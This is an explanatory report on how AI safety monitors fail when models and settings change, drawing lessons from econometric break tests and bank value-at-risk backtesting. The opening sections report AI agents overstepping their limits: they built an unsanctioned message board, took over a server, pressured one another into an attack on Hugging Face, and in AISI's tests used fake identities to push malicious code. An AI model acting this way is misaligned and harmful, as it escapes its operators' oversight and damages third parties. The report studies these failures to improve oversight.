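OpenAI had seen parts of the problem much earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and one agent using a message board that agents had improvised on a shared server. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

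The agents' heavy use of the server caused an outage on 4 July. This time, responders found that agents had taken control of the server. The responders rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had created a new board. After the alert of 19 July, staff took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the evaluation.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board in early July or understand why communication between agents mattered. Behaviour of this kind also does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety and security incidents. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood even the July intrusion mainly as a security issue. A security team that treats such behaviour as a server fault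 will repair the server but may never investigate why the agents were cooperating.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, gives a less forgiving reading, in which OpenAI staff saw the message board several times and decided not to halt the work or tell their superiors. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signs, and says it is still reviewing how it handled them. Its account does not establish whether the team in May misjudged what it saw or had no clear way to report it.

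Outside evidence on this question is thin. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, and two METR staff members spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they examined the period from 26 June to 13 July, so they covered neither the observation in May nor the alert of 19 July. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) found the limits of the investigation even more alarming than the incident.

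The investigators provide independent evidence on the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes one case in which an agent recognised that it should not harm a real company's systems and paused, then went ahead after another agent posted its approval with a six-minute deadline. A test with a single agent would have shown the initial hesitation but not the effect of the other agent's message. Some agents refused to take part, so contact with other agents did not affect them all in the same way.

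### Monitors that fail and monitors that are absent

The share of harmful actions that a monitor catches depends on where it runs as well as how accurate it is:

overall catch rate = coverage × catch rate where the monitor runs

Coverage here is the share of harmful actions that take place where the monitor is running. A monitor with a catch rate of 95% and a coverage of 80% catches 76% of harmful actions overall. In the July evaluation, the chain-of-thought monitor had zero coverage, so it could not catch any harmful actions, however accurate it was.

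The probes in the Gemini experiments ran on every prompt but could no longer recognise attacks in long ones. They needed a new design or new training data, whereas a monitor that works but does not cover a new setting only needs to be switched on there. An operator can tell which problem it has by running the monitor on stored records from the new setting, as OpenAI did after the incident.

OpenAI's result suggests that coverage was the main problem, but the test had the benefit of hindsight. The result applies to the monitor OpenAI had deployed by late August, and during its investigation the company had improved its monitor's catch rate for exactly the kinds of behaviour involved. Such targeted improvement can make a large difference. In the MOOD experiments, a guard model missed most of the failures that were absent from its training data.

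A fairer test would run the monitor as it existed in early July, with its original threshold, on all the evaluations from that period and count how often it paged staff about harmless runs. Even so, the older monitor might well have worked, because some agents described their actions openly in their reasoning. One wrote that an attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra write out their reasoning less often, so the same monitor may have less text to check.

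The alert of 27 June shows that even a working monitor in the right place may not be enough. The monitor detected suspicious activity two weeks before the breach, but staff let the evaluation continue. They might have responded the same way to a page from the chain-of-thought monitor. OpenAI has since introduced a rule that responders to its most severe alerts should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

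OpenAI has also extended its monitoring, partly through requirements tied to a model's capability. By November, the monitoring covered all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

### Internet access at the AI Security Institute

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face incident, AISI found that agents in one of its own tests had targeted real people and organisations. In the worst case described in AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

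AISI had given these agents internet access so that they could use the same resources as a human attacker, and it had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Because the agents had not escaped the test environment, monitoring for escapes would not have flagged anything.

AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions outside the agents' task, spread across 10 runs. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were not independent, which makes the difference between the models less informative. One agent left accounts and instructions on the public internet, later agents found and used them, and most of the 19 actions came from this one chain of activity.

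Some prompts also contained errors that made the task look impossible to complete within its limits. These errors cannot fully explain the behavior, because agents also exceeded the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. AISI was not monitoring the agents' actions in real time. It acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models became more capable. Recalibrating a classifier would not have fixed this, because the outdated assumption was in a decision about risk.

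The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October, it had tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring of evaluations, and begun resuming most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The monitor should be able to flag or block an action outside the task before the run ends, but how often it will do so is still unknown.

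Safety comparisons can depend heavily on the setting, as later tests of GPT-6 Astra showed. Astra never exceeded its authorised scope in OpenAI's own test, but in simulations by UK AISI, it carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The two tests measure different behaviour, so both results can be correct, but a developer who had seen only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion about Astra.

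Similar incidents have occurred at other companies. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing before release. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of further agent incidents across all the major AI companies. These cases do not show how often such incidents happen in ordinary use, because the OpenAI and AISI tests combined very hard tasks with reduced safeguards, and AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

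### Systems that keep learning after release

When a model gains a new tool or internet connection, the change happens on a particular date, and the operator can repeat its tests then. Today's large language models also generally have fixed weights between updates, so test results apply to the same model until the next version. With continual learning, a model's weights would change as it learned from its users. There would be no particular date for retesting, and test results would start to go out of date as soon as the developer obtained them.

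The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant that learns from whatever satisfies its users. Users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, such as testing their own company's security, so the assistant may gradually stop refusing without anyone attacking it. It could also pick up dangerous knowledge from legitimate discussions, or learn to behave more cautiously when a conversation resembles a test.

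Suppose such an assistant refuses 95% of a set of harmful requests at release, and the rate then falls by half a percentage point a week, reaching 82% after six months. An operator who runs 500 test requests every week and compares each result with the previous week's would be unlikely to notice the decline, because a test of this size can reliably detect only falls of about 4 points or more. The operator could reliably detect it after about nine or ten weeks by comparing each result with the original one.

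The initiative proposes limits of this kind on how far a model may move from the version that evaluators tested, with a new evaluation if it exceeds them. The choice of measure is critical. In a retrospective analysis of a training run behind the July incident, OpenAI found that the rate of more serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply, but a limit on the overall rate would not have detected this because that rate stayed roughly constant.

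Changes to the weights are also harder to undo than changes to stored information. An operator can delete a harmful document from a model's memory, but nobody can reliably remove a specific habit from its weights. OpenAI's message board may be an example. Rebuilding the server erased the agents' notes, but agents that had trained while the old board existed created a new one. They might have had the same idea without that training, so the new board does not prove that they had learned the habit.

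Continuous testing would not fully solve the problem, because a model that learns from all its conversations would also learn from the tests. The developer would at least have to keep test conversations out of the training data. The initiative also suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each update, but current methods for finding these mechanisms assume that the model stays fixed. In January 2026, the initiative considered continual learning at scale still some way off for frontier models.

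## What finance learned from structural breaks

Economists have much longer experience than AI developers with measurements that stop applying. They estimate a relationship from past data, and the estimate becomes wrong when a change in government policy or a market panic causes a structural break in that relationship. Banks compare their risk forecasts with their profits and losses every day, so there is a long record of how those forecasts performed before, during and after sudden changes.

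AI researchers have borrowed some of the methods. Zhou and colleagues, for example, took the idea of a calibration set from econometrics. But the finance research does not discuss AI, so any wider comparison is an analogy and not something these economists found.

### Policies that break their own forecasts

By the 1960s, economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship known as the Phillips curve. Large forecasting models included it and implied that a government could lower unemployment permanently by accepting permanently higher inflation. In 1976, Robert Lucas explained in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* why this does not follow.

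In Lucas's example, a firm sees the price of its own product rise but cannot tell whether demand for the product has grown or all prices are rising. It therefore produces more whenever inflation is higher than it expected:

output above trend = a · (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose a is 0.5 and everyone expects 2% inflation. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above trend. An economist with decades of such data would find a stable relationship between inflation and output, and might recommend 4% inflation every year. But once firms expect 4%, output returns to its trend while inflation stays at 4%.

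The value of a can change too. It depends on how much of a price rise firms attribute to their own market:

a = β · τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ² is the variance of prices between markets, σ² is the variance of the general price level, and β is how strongly firms respond to a price rise they believe is specific to their own product. If β is 1 and the two variances are equal, a is 0.5. If a new policy triples the variance of the general price level, a falls to 0.25, because firms learn that most price rises are unrelated to their own product.

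Lucas concluded that good short-term forecasts are no evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy. Forecasters of the time kept their models accurate by adjusting them to recent errors, which works while people's behaviour changes slowly. But some policies change behaviour at once. For example, when everyone knows a tax surcharge is temporary, people immediately spend a larger share of their remaining income.

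The Lucas critique shows that a relationship can break, but does not establish whether a particular one did. Keynesian economists disputed that it explained why unemployment and inflation both rose in the 1970s, and tried to measure how much policy changes had altered people's behaviour.

Attackers are the closest parallel in AI monitoring. A catch rate measured on attacks that people wrote against the old safeguards may not hold under new ones, because attackers will look for whatever the new safeguards miss. The argument applies less to a probe that fails after quantisation, since the model's activations do not change in response to the probe. It would apply again if the developer trained the model to satisfy the monitor.

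Lucas also thought that the effects of a policy are easier to predict if the government announces a clear rule, because citizens and forecasters then share the same expectations. That advice works poorly for safeguards, because an announcement would also help attackers prepare.

### Tests for known and unknown dates

In 1960, the economist Gregory Chow proposed a test for a break at a known date. It fits one line to all the data, then fits separate lines to the data before and after the date, and compares the errors:

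F = [(S₁ − S₂) / k] / [S₂ / (n − 2k)]

S₁ is the sum of squared errors with one line, S₂ is the sum with two, k is the number of coefficients in each line, and n is the number of observations. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

A test for a break at a chosen date is valid only if the choice of date does not depend on the data. *Parameter Instability in Linear Models* (1992) uses the oil shock of 1974 as an example. Economists consider it a turning point because they saw output slow down afterwards, so testing for a break in 1974 partly tests for a slowdown they have already seen.

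If the date of a break is unknown, an economist can run the test for every possible date and keep the largest result. The largest of many results will often be high by chance, so it needs a stricter threshold, which Donald Andrews worked out in 1993. For one coefficient and a 1% risk of a false alarm, *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) gives a threshold of 12.16, compared with 6.63 for a known date.

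This test usually leaves out the first and last 15% of the data, because estimates from a few observations are unreliable. It is therefore weak at finding recent breaks. In a year of daily data, the final 15% is more than seven weeks, which is the period an operator cares about most.

Hansen applied the method to US economic growth from 1960 to 2011. The test statistic was 27, just above the 1% threshold of 26.72 for a model with seven coefficients. But a simulation-based version of the test, which is more reliable in small samples, gave a 10.6% probability of such a result by chance. The ordinary version assumes that the inputs to the relationship had no break of their own. If they did, the test can falsely indicate that the relationship changed. AI operators face the same difficulty when they try to tell a change in inputs (covariate shift) from a change in the relationship between inputs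 and outputs (concept shift).

The evidence for a fall in the volatility of growth was much stronger. Both versions of the test detected a drop in the variance from 14.8 to 4.9 around 1983, but the date was hard to establish. One method gave a 90% confidence interval of only three quarters, all in 1983, while another gave an interval from late 1980 to late 1993.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended these methods to several breaks in the same data. With n observations, trying every combination of three break dates takes a number of regressions proportional to n³, but their algorithm needs only about n², however many breaks there are. Monitoring an AI system can also require finding several breaks. The three faults in Claude Code in spring 2026 created six in less than seven weeks, one at each fault's start and end.

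All of these tests examine a fixed set of past data. Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996) showed that a test repeated whenever new data arrive will eventually signal a break that never happened, with probability one. If the results were independent, a monthly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Their paper, *Monitoring Structural Change*, proposes two procedures that control the overall false-alarm probability in long samples. One uses cumulative sums, as Page's chart does.

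After confirming a break, forecasters have to decide which data to keep. Older data are biased, but estimates from only a few new observations are very noisy, so the best forecast can use some of both. Hansen finds little advantage in complicated methods of combining them and recommends using only the data since the break. For an AI operator, this would mean starting a new baseline after each significant update and accepting that it will be imprecise at first.

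### How banks test value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a bank expects to exceed on a small share of days, usually 1%. If a bank's one-day VaR is €100 million, it expects to lose more than that on two or three trading days a year. Each such day is called an exceedance. VaR does not measure how large the loss will be on those days.

Banks calculate VaR with their own models, and supervisors use the result to set how much capital a bank must hold against trading losses. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) introduced a simple check on these models. Every quarter, the bank counts the days in the last 250 trading days when its trading loss exceeded VaR. Up to four puts the model in the green zone, which normally carries no penalty. Five to nine puts it in the yellow zone, where the model's accuracy is in doubt, and ten or more puts it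 in the red zone.

If the model is sound and the days are independent, the probability of exactly j exceedances is

P(j) = C(250, j) · 0.01ʲ · 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ʲ

where C(250, j) is the number of ways to choose j days out of 250. The same formula with a higher rate gives the results for faulty models:

| True exceedance rate | Expected in 250 days | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% (sound model) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
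| 2% | 5.0 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 10.0 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A sound model therefore comes under suspicion in about one test in nine, while a model with twice the intended rate passes 44% of the time. The committee knew this and chose three zones because no single threshold separates sound models from unsound ones well enough.

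These figures assume that the model was faulty for all 250 days. After a sudden break, the count still includes days from before it. If the exceedance rate jumps from 1% to 3%, the expected count t trading days later is

2.5 + 0.02t

so it takes 125 trading days, or about six months, to reach five. It never gets beyond 7.5, and even after 250 days with this fault, a model has only a 22% chance of being in the red zone at any one test. Over three years, more than half of such models would land there at least once. The quarterly schedule can add up to three months to any delay.

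The penalty was a higher capital requirement, which rose from three times a bank's VaR to 3.4 times with five exceedances and four times with ten. In the yellow zone, a bank could avoid the increase only by proving that its model was sound. A later version of the rule, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), has different multipliers but the same zone boundaries.

Banks also have a reason to report a low VaR, because a lower figure reduces the capital they need. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2016), in *Strategic under reporting of bank risk*, found that when a bank's equity capital fell, it had substantially more exceedances in the following quarter. The effect was especially strong when the whole financial system was under stress. A monitor can therefore lose accuracy in a crisis both because conditions have changed and because the people running it have an incentive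 to understate risk.

### The financial crisis and March 2020

O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, studied five large US banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis that began in 2007. Over the whole period, four of the five banks had exceedance rates statistically consistent with the expected 1%, but almost all the exceedances at every bank happened during the crisis. VaR was about twice as high as it needed to be at most of the banks before the crisis, and it was much too low during the crisis. These errors offset each other in the average, so the forecasts looked nearly accurate over the whole period.

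The banks' models adapted slowly because they used one to five years of past market data, about three on average, and the banks took about a month on average to add new data. A comparison model that gave more weight to recent volatility still had too many exceedances in the crisis, but it had fewer than the banks' models, and its exceedances were not clustered. However, its risk estimate sometimes rose too much after a single day of large losses, and it could not identify which of a bank's positions were causing the risk.

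An earlier study of six large US banks had found a similar cluster of exceedances after Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998, although the banks' VaR estimates were too cautious overall.

Deutsche Bank expected two or three exceedances a year and had 35 in 2008, according to its *Pillar 3 Report* for that year. The bank attributed most of them to extreme market events and maintained that its model was still appropriate under normal conditions. Campbell reports in *The risk of value-at-risk* that exceedances also soared in 2008 at the major banks surveyed by *Risk* magazine.

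Deutsche Bank's model used the last 261 trading days and gave each the same weight. The effect of this choice is easy to calculate for a simplified bank whose daily results follow a normal distribution and whose volatility suddenly doubles:

| Trading days since volatility doubled | Volatility in the model (true value 2.00) | Chance of an exceedance that day |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.00 | 12.2% |
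| 20 | 1.11 | 9.9% |
| 65 | 1.32 | 6.2% |
| 130 | 1.58 | 3.3% |
| 261 | 2.00 | 1.0% |

This bank would have about 11 exceedances in the first year, about half of them in the first three months. Deutsche Bank had three times as many, so its volatility must have made larger or repeated jumps, or its losses must have been more extreme than a normal distribution would produce. The table shows that a monitor can recover from a regime shift without anyone repairing it, but only after most of the exceedances have occurred.

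The committee had foreseen in the 1996 rule that a "major regime shift" could push even a good model into the red zone. Several exceedances with a single cause are weaker evidence of a bad model than the same number with separate causes, so the committee let supervisors make an exception, but only in extraordinary circumstances.

Supervisors acted on similar reasoning in 2020. When COVID-19 spread in March, market volatility rose and many banks again had clusters of exceedances. In April, the European Central Bank temporarily reduced part of the multiplier that determines banks' capital. In June, the European Union passed a law that let supervisors disregard exceedances that did not come from faults in the model. This relief made sense if higher capital requirements would have forced banks to cut back during a crisis, but it also made the rule most lenient when the models were performing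 worst.

### Monitors that help to cause the break

A bank's risk limit can itself make a market less stable. Suppose that a bank must keep its VaR below €100 million and that the value of its portfolio has a daily volatility of 1%. It can then hold up to

€100 million / (2.33 × 1%) ≈ €4.3 billion

because a normally distributed loss exceeds 2.33 standard deviations on 1% of days. If volatility rises to 2%, the maximum falls to about €2.15 billion and the bank has to sell half its portfolio. When many banks do this together, their sales push down prices and increase volatility, which lowers the maximum again.

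The economists Jon Danielsson, Hyun Song Shin and Jean-Pierre Zigrand developed this argument. O'Brien and Berkowitz, in *Estimating Bank Trading Risk*, explain that it also works in reverse, since low volatility encourages institutions to buy and pushes prices up. A limit that looks prudent for each bank may then make a crash more likely for all of them.

A possible example came in August 2007, when several funds that traded shares by statistical rules lost unusually large amounts within days. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a simple strategy that bought shares that had recently done badly and sold those that had done well. Without borrowed money, it lost 6.85% from 7 to 9 August and gained 5.92% on 10 August. They suspected that a large fund's hurried sale of its holdings had caused losses at funds with similar holdings, leading them to sell too. The quick recovery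 fits this explanation, but Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' trades.

The evidence from banks is less clear. O'Brien and Szerszen found that banks' VaR moved together much more closely during the crisis than before it, as the theory predicts. But they attribute this mainly to a slow rise in VaR across the banks, rather than to an immediate shared response. Slow models would also have forced fewer sudden sales, so a more accurate monitor could make this kind of feedback worse.

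A bank can also raise its VaR limit. In 2008, Deutsche Bank raised the limit for its investment banking division in several steps, from €105 million to €155 million, because new market data had raised the division's VaR. This may have been better than selling into a falling market, but the limit could no longer restrain the bank as it had at the start of the year.

This mechanism has no exact equivalent in AI, because companies do not have to sell anything when a monitor raises an alarm. The risk of shared models is more relevant, because an attack that gets past one company's guard model will probably get past every other company that uses the same one. Using different guard models may not help much, because the five that Feng and colleagues combined in the MOOD experiments tended to make the same mistakes.

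### Stress periods, scenarios and capital

Regulators responded to the crisis by adopting new rules, known as Basel II.5, in 2009. IFLR's *PRIMER* on market risk lists several weaknesses that the crisis exposed: VaR was misleading in times of stress and assumed that banks could sell their positions within a fixed period, and the existing rules did not properly cover the risk that borrowers would default.

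One of the new requirements was stressed VaR. The bank applies its model to its current portfolio but uses market data from a year of severe stress, such as 2008. A few calm years therefore don't lower the result, which addresses the main fault in the banks' record. But the stress period still comes from the past, so stressed VaR may miss a crisis that affects different markets.

Stress tests have a similar weakness, although they can include events that have never happened. During 2008, Deutsche Bank updated its scenarios to reflect the market shocks of 2007 and early 2008. In several cases, the new scenarios were still less severe than what happened later that year. They also did not include the severe illiquidity that kept the bank from selling or hedging its positions in some loans, convertible bonds and credit derivatives as planned.

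The same report shows how much a test's result can depend on the scenario. Deutsche Bank estimated its funding shortfall eight weeks after a market shock. For the end of 2008, the shortfall was €3 billion under the old scenario and €57 billion under a new one that included the knock-on effects seen since autumn 2007. The bank could have covered either amount, but the old scenario alone would have made the risk look much smaller.

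Capital buffers protect a bank while its risk model adjusts, without requiring the bank to predict what will go wrong. If volatility doubles while the VaR model stays the same, a buffer of three times the reported VaR is still 1.5 times the true VaR. The penalty for exceedances adds much less protection because it raises the multiplier by at most a third, even when the true VaR has doubled.

Under the 1996 rule, the penalty also stopped growing at ten exceedances, so a bank with 35 faced the same penalty as one with ten. Switzerland imposed higher multipliers on banks with more than ten, according to Credit Suisse.

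Some of these remedies have obvious AI counterparts, such as testing a monitor on the worst past attacks or limiting an agent's permissions in case the monitor fails. But a bank with enough capital can absorb a loss and continue, whereas an AI system could cause irreversible harm, which no reserve can compensate for.

### Where banks have better data and developers better dates

A bank knows its profit or loss at the end of every day, and anyone can compare it with the forecast. An AI operator may never learn which interactions were harmful. But a bank collects only about 250 daily results a year, while an AI service with a million interactions a week handles that many interactions in about two and a half minutes.

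Labelling a small random sample would not solve the problem, because the sample would contain hardly any harmful interactions. Backtesting works for VaR partly because the bank chose to forecast a loss that should happen two or three times a year.

An AI operator could do something similar with an event that software records automatically, such as an agent attempting an action that its permissions block. The operator could forecast the number of attempts per hour and set a limit that it expects the number to exceed in 1% of hours. It would then have 250 results in less than 11 days. Neighbouring hours would be less independent than trading days, so the zones would need adjustment.

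Developers have a large advantage over a bank that finds out about a market crash when it arrives. They know when many of their breaks happen because they choose when to replace a model, rewrite a prompt or add a tool. If they log these changes, they can test for a break at a known date. With one coefficient, a 1% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, testing for a break at an unknown date would require up to about 60% more data.

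The log has to exist before anyone looks at the results. Complaints about Claude rose sharply on 29 August 2025, the day Anthropic changed how it distributed requests. An analyst could properly use the easier test if the date came from the record of server changes, but choosing it because of the complaints would repeat the mistake with the 1974 oil shock. Frequent updates still bring back the problem of repeated testing, since a developer that tests 100 harmless releases at a 1% false-alarm rate has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

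Customers are in a worse position because they have no date to test when an update is silent. Developers also do not choose when attackers discover a new method or when users start bringing a chatbot different problems. To detect these changes, developers need the tests for unknown dates, which have higher thresholds and are weak at the end of the data.

A developer can also run the old and new versions on the same inputs, and can often restore the old one if the new one does worse. A bank cannot trade in last year's market alongside this year's, or return to it. But the comparison only reveals problems the developer tests for. When OpenAI changed GPT-4o in April 2025, it knew when the change happened and had both versions, but its release process had no test for sycophancy.

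## What developers and rules require when a system changes

Developers choose when to update their own systems, so a rule can require them to test when they do. It is harder to decide which changes should require a test. Large companies set out their answers in safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they look for and what they will do if they find them. Twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published such a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

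### Fixed intervals and safety margins

Early frameworks called for new tests at fixed intervals of time or effective compute (the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms). Later versions rely more on judgement about whether a change matters.

| Developer | Early rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | February 2026: a risk report every three to six months |
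| OpenAI | 2023: every doubling of effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | April 2025: new external releases, large advances in ability, significant changes in deployment |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of progress in fine-tuning | September 2025: regular tests with an alert threshold below the dangerous level |

An interval is only safe if the test gives its warning early enough. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of C, and that the warning test turns positive at C/m. If the developer tests at every k-fold increase, a model can fall just short of the warning level at one test and reach

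k · C/m

by the next. This is below C as long as m is larger than k. Anthropic's 2023 policy tested at every fourfold increase and aimed for a sixfold margin, so the next test would come at no more than two-thirds of the dangerous level.

This works if ability rises predictably with compute, but it may not. GPT-6 Astra's unwritten-reasoning time horizon was 5 to 13 times as long as GPT-5.5's, a far bigger jump than the trend implied. Ability can also rise without further training. UK AISI found that agents' measured ability changes when evaluators let them use more compute during a test, so a company that raises its customers' compute limit may be selling a more capable system than the one it tested.

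OpenAI's 2025 framework deals with this more directly. It calls for new tests if a change in how the company deploys an existing model could make earlier reports on the model's abilities or safeguards outdated. Giving the model a new tool could therefore require new tests even if its weights stay the same. But the framework covers only a few severe risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so it would not have required a test for sycophancy when OpenAI updated GPT-4o that April.

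Google DeepMind sets its alert threshold at the point where a model might reach a dangerous level before the next test. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or lower the threshold. This keeps the gap between the threshold and the dangerous level in line with recent progress, but the first unusually large jump can still cross it.

Anthropic's current schedule is again based on the calendar, with a report every three to six months. That interval suits gradual drift, but a company that switches models the day after a report needs to test the new model separately.

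The frameworks also differ on internal use, where a model can cause harm before its release. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists misuse by staff, theft, and harmful actions by the system itself as risks. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards mainly before external release, while one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. In 2025, Google DeepMind extended its reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

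### Updates under European and Californian law

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose a systemic risk. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for the model's safety no longer holds.

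The code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, a change in how people use the model, serious incidents and near misses. New evidence that earlier tests do not reflect real use also counts. A developer that makes a change deliberately must complete the new risk assessment before releasing the update. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

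These triggers are broader than those in the company frameworks because they cover the model, its harness and its users. But a developer can act only on changes it knows about. If an update cuts a monitor's catch rate from 95% to 60% while the number of flags stays about the same, the developer may have no reason to suspect a problem.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law does not define how large a modification has to be, but large developers have to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether one is substantial. They also have to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months by default.

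The law would probably not have required a new report for the software update that preceded Grok's antisemitic posts, because the update changed the prompt but not the model. But requiring a report for every prompt edit would produce thousands of reports, few of which would contain anything important.

### Monitoring tied to a capability level

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI introduced a rule requiring it to monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model "of Sol capability or higher" (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). "Sol" refers to GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the breach.

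OpenAI added a stricter rule for Astra. On 7 August, the company announced it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and extended monitoring to all uses of the model with tools.

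OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model was at the Critical level. Waiting for that confirmation would have delayed the stricter rules by 25 days. By acting when it could not rule out the danger, OpenAI gained a safety margin without having to estimate precisely how close the danger was.

A rule of this kind mainly prevents gaps in coverage. When a team starts a new evaluation with a sufficiently capable model and tools, it must turn on the monitor, even if nobody has considered the specific risk. The rule would have covered the evaluation behind the July breach. However, it does not make the monitor more accurate, and newer models may give the monitor less reasoning to read.

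The rule also depends on a correct estimate of the model's ability. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry report on how companies test for dangerous abilities, describes the science of this testing as rapidly advancing. A model may cross the rule's capability level partway through training, so a developer has to test intermediate versions as well as the finished one. A large group of agents below that level could still cause trouble that none of them would cause alone.

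### OpenAI's layered system

The monitoring system described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) is a cascade with four automated layers, followed by people:

| Layer | What does the checking |
|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes |
| 1 | A model that reviews the activity |
| 2 | An investigative agent |
| 3 | An automated investigation |
| Response | Staff |

The probes check every token the model produces. They pass anything suspicious to more capable and more expensive systems, which examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning, and the full sequence of events. These systems look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a concern. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams.

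Several layers reduce false alarms, but they can also lose real cases. If each of the four automated layers passes on 95% of the harmful activity it receives, the share that reaches a person is

0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

The first layer matters most when the model changes. Duan found that fine-tuning can make an old probe much less accurate, and anything the probes miss never reaches the better monitors in later layers. An operator should therefore recalibrate the probes for each new version and send a random sample of unflagged activity to the later layers.

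OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current internal traffic, and has people try to evade the monitors. These methods cover different kinds of change. Testing on recorded incidents shows whether the monitor still catches known failures after an update. An audit of current traffic can find new kinds of failure if it includes activity the probes did not flag. If reviewers check 1,000 unflagged runs and find nothing, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such runs contain a problem they would recognise.

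In the best published result on a recorded incident, OpenAI found that its monitor would have paged staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but the company had improved the monitor for such behaviour before running the test. An earlier monitor for OpenAI's coding agents flagged everything that employees reported themselves, along with other behaviour. This is also encouraging, although employees report only what they notice.

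In July 2026, UK AISI published early lessons from its specialists' attempts to defeat the internal monitors of frontier AI companies. Unlike a collection of past incidents, an outside team can look for weaknesses that the monitor's designers did not think of.

### Comparing the new version with the old

Before releasing an update, a developer can run the old and new versions on the same requests. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends using two sets of requests for this. The regression set stays the same for every update. The other set is new each time and deliberately differs from past data, so it can reveal problems with unfamiliar requests. A regression set alone is not enough. For example, one made up of short prompts would not have revealed that one of the cyberattack probes for Gemini missed 88% of long attacks.

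Abbas and colleagues also propose a simple measure of how much an update changes. They record the type of outcome for each request, such as an answer, a refusal to answer, a referral to a person or permission for an action. The measure is the share of requests on which the two versions differ:

D = P[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

where g(x) is the outcome for request x.

Suppose the old version refuses 300 of 10,000 test requests. The new version also refuses 300, but it answers 100 that the old one refused and refuses 100 that the old one answered. The refusal rate is still 3%, so a dashboard would show no change. But the two versions differ on 200 of the 10,000 requests, so D is 2%, and staff can read those 200 cases to see whether the update made the system better or worse.

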